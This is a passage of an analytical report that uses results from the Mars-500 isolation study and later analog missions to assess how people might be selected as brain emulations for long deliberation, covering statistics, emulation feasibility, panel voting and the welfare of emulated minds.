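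To estimate a rate of about two-thirds to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 85 independent people, or fourteen crews of six. Running that many 520-day missions consecutively in one facility would take 20 years. Researchers would need more people if crewmates tend to have similar outcomes. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 within crews would raise the number by half, to about 128.

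### Later crews

Of the studies with published results, the 180-day Chinese study is the closest to a replication. Yuan and colleagues report that the organisers chose four people from 2,110 candidates, and that one, subject C, reacted differently from the rest. His stress score averaged 3.4, compared with 1.6 for the other three, and his anxiety score 2.6, compared with 1.3. He fidgeted most, especially in the first month, and in the second month the tension in his jaw muscles rose to 38 per cent above its starting level. His stress and anxiety fell after he left confinement.

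As in Mars-500, one carefully selected volunteer found confinement much harder than his crewmates did, and showed it early. But one person in four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 to 81 per cent. The study also doesn't test whether other people would develop a rhythm like crewmember b's, because everyone went to bed and got up at the same time and the team had no continuous sleep recordings.

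Later crews in the Moscow facility have provided less evidence on this point. The 120-day SIRIUS-19 study had much better lighting than Mars-500, with at least 400 lux scheduled from 7:00 to 23:00, as Glos and colleagues describe. If dim light was the main reason b's sleep drifted, such drift should be rarer there, but the team recorded too few nights to tell.

SIRIUS-21 lasted 254 days, from November 2021 to July 2022. *Metabolomic signatures associated with muscle dysfunction during the SIRIUS-21 space analog mission* reports that one woman left early because of an injury, leaving two women and three men. The paper is about muscle, so it does not show whether the crew's moods or sleep diverged as the Mars-500 crew's had.

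Other researchers have combined several crews to get a larger sample. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* (2025) covers 64 people from the two SIRIUS missions and from HERA, a NASA habitat in Houston. With 64 independent people, researchers could estimate a rate of two-thirds to within about 12 percentage points. But 52 of the 64 were in HERA, where missions lasted only 45 days, so their data can't show who would struggle in the tenth month. The sample is still useful for studying how support from family, crewmates or mission control relates to stress.

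*Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (2026) tracked a winter team on a ten-month Antarctic mission with proximity sensors and repeated questionnaires. Strain between people grew, subgroups formed and team members became more suspicious, although they lived close together. The Mars-500 crew spent less time together as the months passed, but the men reported few conflicts with each other. The Antarctic results are mainly about how the team changed, so they provide less evidence on whether the same individuals struggled throughout.

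NASA's CHAPEA missions should eventually provide a better comparison. In each, four volunteers spend 378 days in a habitat of about 160 square metres at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. According to NASA, the second crew entered on 19 October 2025. Loggins (2026) reports in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* that they came out after the full 378 days. After the first mission, NASA said the next two would be nearly identical so that researchers could combine data from more people. Suzanne Bell of NASA told Good Morning America that having three missions was meant to rule out the "anomaly of a particular crew or individuals".

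NASA does not appear to have published behavioural results from either completed mission. The three crews will total only twelve people. If eight of them were affected, the same proportion as in Mars-500, the confidence interval for that proportion would still run from 35 to 90 per cent. Repeating the mission will be more useful for showing whether some problems occur in every crew.

Overall, the later studies support the general finding that people react to confinement very differently. Research on attention and memory also supports it, showing stable group averages but a few vulnerable individuals. None of these studies confirms that two-thirds of a crew will be affected or that the same problems will recur.

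### What might predict good adaptation

Crewmembers c and d both slept regularly, had by far the highest vigour scores and were the men the others talked to most. But researchers recorded all of this during or after the mission, so it may be a result of coping well. The men filled in the social desirability scale before the mission, but c and d both had ordinary scores, so it would not have helped predict that they would cope well.

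No characteristic could have passed an ordinary significance test as a predictor of who would be unaffected. There are 15 ways to choose two men out of six, so a trait that only two of the men have, such as a particular gene variant, would single out c and d by chance one time in 15, or 6.7 per cent. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, even though the prediction would be perfect. With 91 experiments on the same crew, somebody could probably find several such traits.

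The same caution applies to subject C in the Chinese study. Before the confinement, he had the lowest fitness of the four men and the highest levels of cortisol and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. These might have been warning signs, but they could also be due to chance. The team took dozens of measurements, and on each one he had a one in four chance of being at a given end of the range.

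Basner and colleagues listed qualities they thought a Mars crew would need, including insight into one's own abilities, mental endurance and biological adaptability. The list is sensible and, they note, agrees with polar research, but they did not measure these qualities in the Mars-500 crew.

The evidence on sleep loss is firmer. People differ consistently in how badly it affects them, and these differences are partly genetic. The research that Basner and colleagues cite includes a twin study and studies of variants of two genes, PER3 and HLA-DQB1. The team had wanted to collect genetic and hormonal markers from the Mars-500 crew before the mission, but practical obstacles prevented this. Such a marker might have shown that f would cope badly with short nights, but not necessarily that he would develop insomnia, which is a separate vulnerability.

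*Bidirectional Predictors Between Neurobehavioural Measures During Total Sleep Deprivation* (2025) examines how sleep before and after a period without sleep relates to performance during it, in 32 healthy adults who spent 14 or 30 days in HERA. A normal night's sleep would be a much easier predictor to measure than a genetic profile or a hormone rhythm. However, staying awake once is different from sleeping six hours a night for a year, so any predictor from this study would need testing on a long mission.

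*We have liftoff* (2025) uses artificial intelligence to look for profiles of people who adapt well. Its data cover 84 people and 16 variables and come from four settings: parabolic flights, a two-month submarine patrol, a survival exercise at sea, and a simulated chemical or nuclear emergency. Only the submarine patrol resembles long confinement. Someone who stays calm for a few hours in a protective suit may still cope badly with a year of monotony, so a profile that fits all four settings might miss what matters most on the way to Mars.

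Selectors also have to consider how people will work together. Pena and Chen (2025), in *Exploring team dynamics and performance in extended space missions using agent-based modeling*, simulated crews on a 500-day Mars mission. Each simulated crew member had a level of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the five traits in a standard model of personality. The crews had either similar or mixed personalities and either similar or mixed skills and roles. Comparing the four combinations separates the effect of personality from that of skills and roles, and shows whether one depends on the other.

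Nobody could run enough real year-long missions to do this properly, so the model is a reasonable way to choose which crews to test. But its results come from the rules Pena and Chen wrote for how personality affects stress and teamwork, not from observing people, and running the program more often will not correct those rules if they are wrong. Mars-500 can't be used to check the model either, because it had a single crew and its published results do not link personality scores to the letters a to f.

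Even a very good selection method would leave some risk. If a third of suitable volunteers were unaffected by long confinement, as in Mars-500, a randomly chosen crew of six would have a 1 in 729 chance of being entirely unaffected. If better selection raised the proportion to 90 per cent, that chance would rise to 53 per cent, and almost half of crews would still include someone who needed help during the mission.

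## What the differences imply for choosing people to emulate

An emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Some writers on the long-term future have considered giving emulated people a very long time to work through hard questions, such as what humanity should value, and then acting on what they decide. Someone would have to choose whom to emulate. Mars-500 is relevant to that choice because long seclusion affected the six men very differently, even though the space agencies had selected all of them.

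### Where the idea comes from

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a goal for an AI as, roughly, whatever a simulated person would eventually settle on if given a powerful computer and as much time to think as they wanted. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying what is good through a procedure for finding out, instead of writing a list. A program could compute the answer in principle, but it would take so long that an AI would have to estimate the result without running the program. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. A related suggestion is that an AI should actually upload a number of people and let them reason about their preferences for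 a million subjective years.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts an economy of emulations, or "ems", that run at up to a thousand times human speed. His forecast concerns work rather than deliberation, but it gives the most detailed picture of how people might be selected and copied. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most ems would descend from the few hundred people who proved most productive in that economy. According to the summary of *The Age of Em*, employers would usually copy whole teams together and delete most copies after a short task.

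In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky discusses digital people as a technology that could help bring about a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. In a companion piece, *Digital People FAQ*, he describes them as very detailed simulations of specific people and calls the technology hypothetical but realistic.

No published work seems to apply Mars-500 to these ideas, so extending its results from six men in Moscow to emulated minds is this report's own inference.

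### How far off emulation is

Nobody can yet emulate even a small animal faithfully. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it reproduces the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly. But it would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one the diary never mentions, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

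The largest wiring map of a whole brain so far covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Making the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

A wiring map also leaves out much of what a working model needs. It gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Earlier in 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly and released a video of the result controlling a virtual fly body. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The Transmitter's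 *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's team then got a virtual fly to walk with a network based on a worm's brain. A virtual fly that walks is therefore poor evidence that the model behind it works like a fly's brain. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company's model was not a full copy.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons estimated that the first human emulation would come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though he said the date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also estimates that it will take a few decades. Advanced AI could shorten this greatly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay, estimates that an emulation might follow artificial general intelligence by a year or more, because slicing,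 staining and scanning brains would still take months.

According to the same essay, learning is the hardest part to emulate. Most current models keep the connections between neurons fixed, so they cannot learn or form memories. An emulated person who forgot yesterday's argument would be useless for deliberation. If the rules for learning were slightly wrong, the emulation might have altered emotions and personality, like the original person after long exposure to a drug.

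This would complicate any test of how well an emulated person copes with seclusion. If she became apathetic in the fourth month, the cause could be the seclusion or a fault in the model. Nobody could compare her with the original, because scanning destroys the brain. The testers would need to record the original's mood, sleep and reasoning thoroughly before the scan.

### What could carry over from Mars-500

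The findings differ in how much they depended on a human body in a particular building.

| Finding in Mars-500 | What it probably depended on | Would it affect emulations? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of leg power | Muscles | No |
| Less movement | Routine, space, motivation | Only through motivation |
| Crewmember b's 25-hour cycle | His body clock and dim light | Designers could prevent it |
| Crewmember f's insomnia and errors | Mostly his brain's control of sleep | Possibly |
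| Crewmember e's low mood | Temperament and circumstances | Probably |
| Distress missing from questionnaires | Habit, and what a man stood to lose | Probably, perhaps more strongly |
| Milder ratings of unpleasant pictures | Unclear | Possibly, if the effect was real |
| Conflict with mission control | Dependence on outside managers | Probably |
| Less weight on benevolence | Seclusion, or franker answers | Possibly |

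Muscle loss is the easiest difference to dismiss. Drifting sleep is nearly as easy to dismiss, because designers could give everyone a bright virtual morning and a dark night. They could also let crewmember b live on a 25-hour day, but he would then often be asleep while his colleagues were awake, unless they did the same.

Emulations could not do without sleep, however. Sleep loss impairs the formation of lasting memories, and a faithful emulation would include the processes responsible. Zanichelli and colleagues note that an emulation may also need signals, such as hormones, from a simulated body. Errors in those signals could cause problems that the Mars-500 crew did not have.

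The psychological findings are more likely to persist in emulations. Hanson told Horgan that ems would inherit mostly the same range of desires as humans, even desires that no longer served a purpose. If he is right, an emulated person could miss her family or get bored, even though neither feeling would help the project. The Mars-500 men may have become less active partly because they lost motivation, and a deliberator who lost motivation might check fewer arguments.

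A virtual world could be much larger and more varied than four metal modules, which might prevent some of the boredom. But someone asked to think until she has the answer doesn't know when she will finish. The Mars-500 men knew when the hatch would open, and the prospect seems to have made them more active near the end.

Friction with supervisors could well be worse for an emulated person than it was for the crew. The men depended on mission control for their timetable, but she would depend on her operators for her surroundings and her continued existence. She would also have a stronger reason to hide unhappiness, because she might believe that admitting it would lead to her deletion.

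Changes in values, such as the Mars-500 crew's declining concern with benevolence, would matter most in someone chosen to decide what humanity should value. Such a change might lead them to a different conclusion, and they might be unable to tell. An engineer whose values changed in the same way could still do good work.

### A 130-day trial in three hours

Basner and colleagues suggested that early signs might reveal who copes badly with confinement. Checking emulations for those signs might be very quick. At a thousand times human speed, the first quarter of Mars-500 (130 days) would take 3.1 hours, and the full 520 days would take 12.5 hours. Testers could run a candidate through the first quarter in a morning, then restart her from the saved starting state in the afternoon.

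Restarting would also allow experiments that are impossible with biological people. One copy could spend 130 days in seclusion while another, started from the same state, did the same work but saw friends every evening. Comparing them would show how seclusion affects that person. Testers could also place copies of one candidate with different colleagues. If she became depressed in every group, her temperament would be the more likely cause, but if it happened in only one, testers should examine that group.

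A hundred runs of one candidate would give a good estimate of how she reacts but almost no evidence of how common her reaction is, because every run emulates the same person. Testers might also be tempted to restart a run because they disliked its conclusions, which would let them choose the answer while appearing only to choose the person. They should set the rules for restarting beforehand and keep a record of every run.

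The thousandfold speed may not be achievable with foreseeable hardware. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a detailed brain model has to update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so at N times human speed each step can take at most 100/N microseconds. All the processors must finish one step before the next begins. With the 20,000 or so high-end AI processors the essay assumes per emulation, the neurons' calculations alone would take 11 microseconds a step. Five times human speed is feasible because it allows 20 microseconds, but ten times allows only 10, which is too few. A thousand times would allow 0.1 microseconds, less than a signal needs to cross the network and return.

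At five times human speed, the 130-day trial would take 26 days. The essay puts the running cost at about $40,000 an hour, so that trial would cost about $25 million and a 520-day trial about $100 million. Both are too expensive to repeat a hundred times for practice. Cheaper methods might be found, but at present the quick trial is a thought experiment, and even the slower one depends on emulations that do not exist.

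A short trial could also miss problems that grow with time, as several did in Mars-500. If a deliberator thought for a thousand subjective years, even a 520-day trial would cover less than 0.2 per cent of that time.

### Copies of one person or a panel of seven

Suppose that each suitable person has a one-in-three chance of adapting so badly that their judgement becomes unreliable. If the organisers emulate one person and run seven copies in the same conditions, then when one copy adapts badly, the others probably will too. A vote among them would therefore leave the risk at about 33 per cent.

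Seven different people are safer if their reactions are independent of one another. A majority vote then fails only if at least four of them adapt badly. With p as the chance for each person, the probability is

P = Σ C(7,k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ, for k = 4 to 7

Here C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of seven. For p = 1/3 this gives (280 + 84 + 14 + 1)/2187, or about 17 per cent, roughly half the risk with copies.

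The advantage reverses if most people adapt badly. For p = 2/3, the majority fails 83 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for one person and their copies. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote makes the more common outcome even more common, so a larger panel would fail even more often.

| Chance that one person adapts badly | Copies of one person fail | Majority of 7 fails | Majority of 15 fails |
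|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 33% | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| 96% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

Mars-500 cannot show which row is right. If only crewmembers e and f are counted as having adapted badly, the rate was one in three. By Basner and colleagues' count of four, it was two in three, with a confidence interval from 22 to 96 per cent. Neither count measures the men's judgement on difficult questions, which is what matters here. Crewmember b slept at odd hours but made the fewest errors on the attention test, and he might have been an excellent panel member.

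It is also optimistic to assume that the members' risks are independent. All seven emulations would come from the same scanning and modelling method, and a flaw in it could affect all of them. If there were a one-in-ten chance of such a flaw, on top of the one-in-three chance for each person, the panel's risk would rise from 17 to about 26 per cent, and adding members could never bring it below 10 per cent. People who live together also influence each other. The organisers could keep the members apart until they vote, but that would make them lonelier.

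A real project would be under financial pressure to copy emulations rather than scan more people. Each additional person needs another destructive brain scan, for which the essay estimates equipment costs of one to two billion dollars, whereas a copy needs only computing time. Copying whole teams, as Hanson describes, would at least preserve the differences between their members, but ten copies of one team would include no one new.

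A better reason to prefer different people is that even if two-thirds of candidates adapt badly, a panel of seven has a 94 per cent chance of including at least one who does not. That person would be outvoted, but might still persuade the others or raise an alarm. Copies of a person who adapted badly might all agree, and an outsider could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that they were right.

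### Should the organisers choose people like c and d?

People like crewmembers c and d, whom Basner and colleagues considered unaffected, would be a natural choice for emulation. A person who sleeps properly and still wants to work after a year is more likely to finish a long argument than someone who is exhausted.

This is a good reason to avoid a severe problem such as f's, but a weaker reason to prefer the calmest person. Nobody knows whether c and d reasoned better than the others, or whether they would cope as well with different colleagues.

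Calm may also come with particular values. Someone who copes easily with seventeen months of seclusion may need company less, be less troubled by other people's distress, or be good at accepting rules. Sandal and Bye report changes in values for the crew as a whole, so their results do not show whether c and d cared about different things from e and f.

Choosing panel members for a trait could bias their answers to questions about that trait. Suppose the panel had to decide whether it is acceptable to keep minds in isolation for centuries. If the organisers had chosen members because isolation did not bother them, the members might sincerely conclude that it is harmless. The same could happen with boredom or obedience.

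Screening by questionnaire also favours people who conceal their problems. A selector who relied on the depression questionnaire alone would have rejected e, the most candid man, and kept f, the least alert.

If 60 of 90 candidates are in distress and half of those 60 hide it, rejecting everyone who admits to distress leaves 60 candidates, of whom 30 are distressed. Screening has helped, since the proportion in distress has fallen from 67 to 50 per cent. But all the remaining distressed candidates hide it, so the organisers will find it much harder to notice when one of them gets worse. Fast trials would strengthen this effect if the organisers repeated them and kept only the copies with the best answers.

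A critic of Hanson raised a similar point about ems in a 2016 Econlib review, asking why employers who can copy only a tiny, hand-picked group would not choose humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He thought selection on that scale would turn Hanson's picture of em society nearly upside down. Uncomplaining workers might be an advantage for a firm, but they could badly weaken a panel that is supposed to find mistakes.

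Replacing e and f, who reported most of the conflict in Mars-500, with two men like c and d would probably have produced a more peaceful crew. But if some of e and f's complaints about mission control were justified, the organisers would have lost useful warnings.

However, complaining about a timetable differs from questioning a bad argument. A man who is irritable because he has slept badly may still go along with the majority on everything important, and a calm man may object. The case against removing people who complain therefore rests on the general risk of losing dissent, and Mars-500 provides little direct evidence for it.

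### Choosing people without rewarding silence

With behavioural measures, testers would rely less on what candidates admit. In Mars-500, such measures revealed f's difficulties when the depression questionnaire did not. For deliberators, the most useful measure would be of their reasoning. Testers could hide errors in long arguments and record who finds them, or give a candidate strong evidence against a view she has defended for weeks and see whether she changes her mind.

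Operators could in principle also record the activity of every cell in an emulated brain. This would make concealment harder, but they would still have to interpret the activity. A change like the weakening of the Mars-500 crew's brain waves need not mean worse thinking. The surveillance might also worsen the mistrust it was meant to detect.

A saved starting state allows another check that is impossible with a human crew. The organisers could start a fresh copy of a deliberator, show her the conclusion an older copy reached after many years, and ask whether the argument convinces her. If it does not, the older copy may have drifted, or she may have learned things that take years to understand. The organisers could not tell which from the disagreement alone, but they would know which argument to examine.

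A mixed panel would address the worry about calm people's values. The organisers could set a minimum standard for sleep and attention, then choose people who differ in temperament, background and willingness to complain. Someone like e could be valuable on such a panel, provided he was not miserable, because he would tell the others about its problems early. The drawback is more friction, and perhaps more people who adapt badly. The table above shows how harmful that could be if the panel simply votes. It would do better to publish its disagreements, including the minority's reasons.

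Rest is easier to provide for emulations than for astronauts. Operators could schedule holidays for them in a pleasant virtual landscape, or pause them all for maintenance without their noticing. Restarting a tired person from a copy saved when she was rested would remove the tiredness, but also everything she had worked out since. For long deliberation, ordinary sleep and time off would probably be more useful.

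Outside contact could relieve loneliness and expose a panel to criticism, but running emulated people at high speed makes it difficult. At a thousand times human speed, a one-minute wait for an outsider's reply would feel like nearly 17 hours to an emulated person. Even a reply after a second and a half would feel as slow to her as the longest communication delay in Mars-500. At five times human speed, the one-minute wait would feel like only five minutes, and the operators could slow her to normal speed for a conversation with a friend.

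Contact also weakens the protection from pressure and manipulation that seclusion is meant to give the deliberators. The organisers could restrict the subjects of conversation, but the Mars-500 crew's week without messages was followed by growing mistrust on both sides. A fixed timetable for contact that operators could not cut as a punishment or to avoid criticism would be safer than letting them decide when to allow it.

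None of these measures alone would make an emulated person trustworthy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* doubts that even a perfect emulation would remain trustworthy in such unusual circumstances, and describes long reflection as particularly hard to emulate, speed up and validate. Mars-500 gives some support to this caution, because selection and training did not prevent lasting problems even in biological men living at normal speed.

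### Trial runs on minds that may suffer

Trials would be a convenient way to find good deliberators, but the people in them might suffer. The essay *Digital people* examines Karnofsky's argument that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a human would be as conscious as a human. Such a person would feel pleasure and pain and deserve moral consideration. Whether silicon can support consciousness is disputed. Mineault is confident that today's virtual fly brains are not conscious, but nobody could be as confident that a faithful copy of a human who pleaded to be let out was not conscious.

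Testing emulations of 100 candidates ten times each for 130 days would add up to 356 years of experience. With enough computers to run them all at once at a thousand times human speed, the tests would take about three hours, and could finish before anyone outside had read a complaint. If one candidate became as unhappy as crew member e, she might become unhappy again in every repetition.

Christiano's definition avoids some of this because an AI would only have to reason about what the simulated person would decide. But to accurately predict the outcome of years of thought, the AI might have to run something close to the person anyway. The 2026 essay raises the same concern about training copies that take less compute to run, which could mean putting someone through years of subjective experience just to collect data.

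Consent before the scan would help but would not be enough. The original might agree to a trial that her copy, four months in, desperately wants to stop. The Mars-500 men were free to walk out, but an emulated person can leave only if someone gives her another place to live and keeps her running. At $40,000 an hour, running her for a year would cost $350 million. The organisers would have a strong financial reason to persuade her to stay, or to pause her and never start her again.

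A responsible project would set aside that money before it scanned anyone. It would begin with biological volunteers who can go home, then try short periods of emulation at a speed a human can follow. It would stop a run when an independent observer saw signs of serious distress. The testers would then learn less about problems that take a year to develop, but they could gradually lengthen the trials for people who wanted to continue.

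These protections might also improve the selection. Candidates who learn that a complaint leads to deletion will learn to report that they are fine, but they have less reason to hide their unhappiness if complaining brings help and a safe way out.
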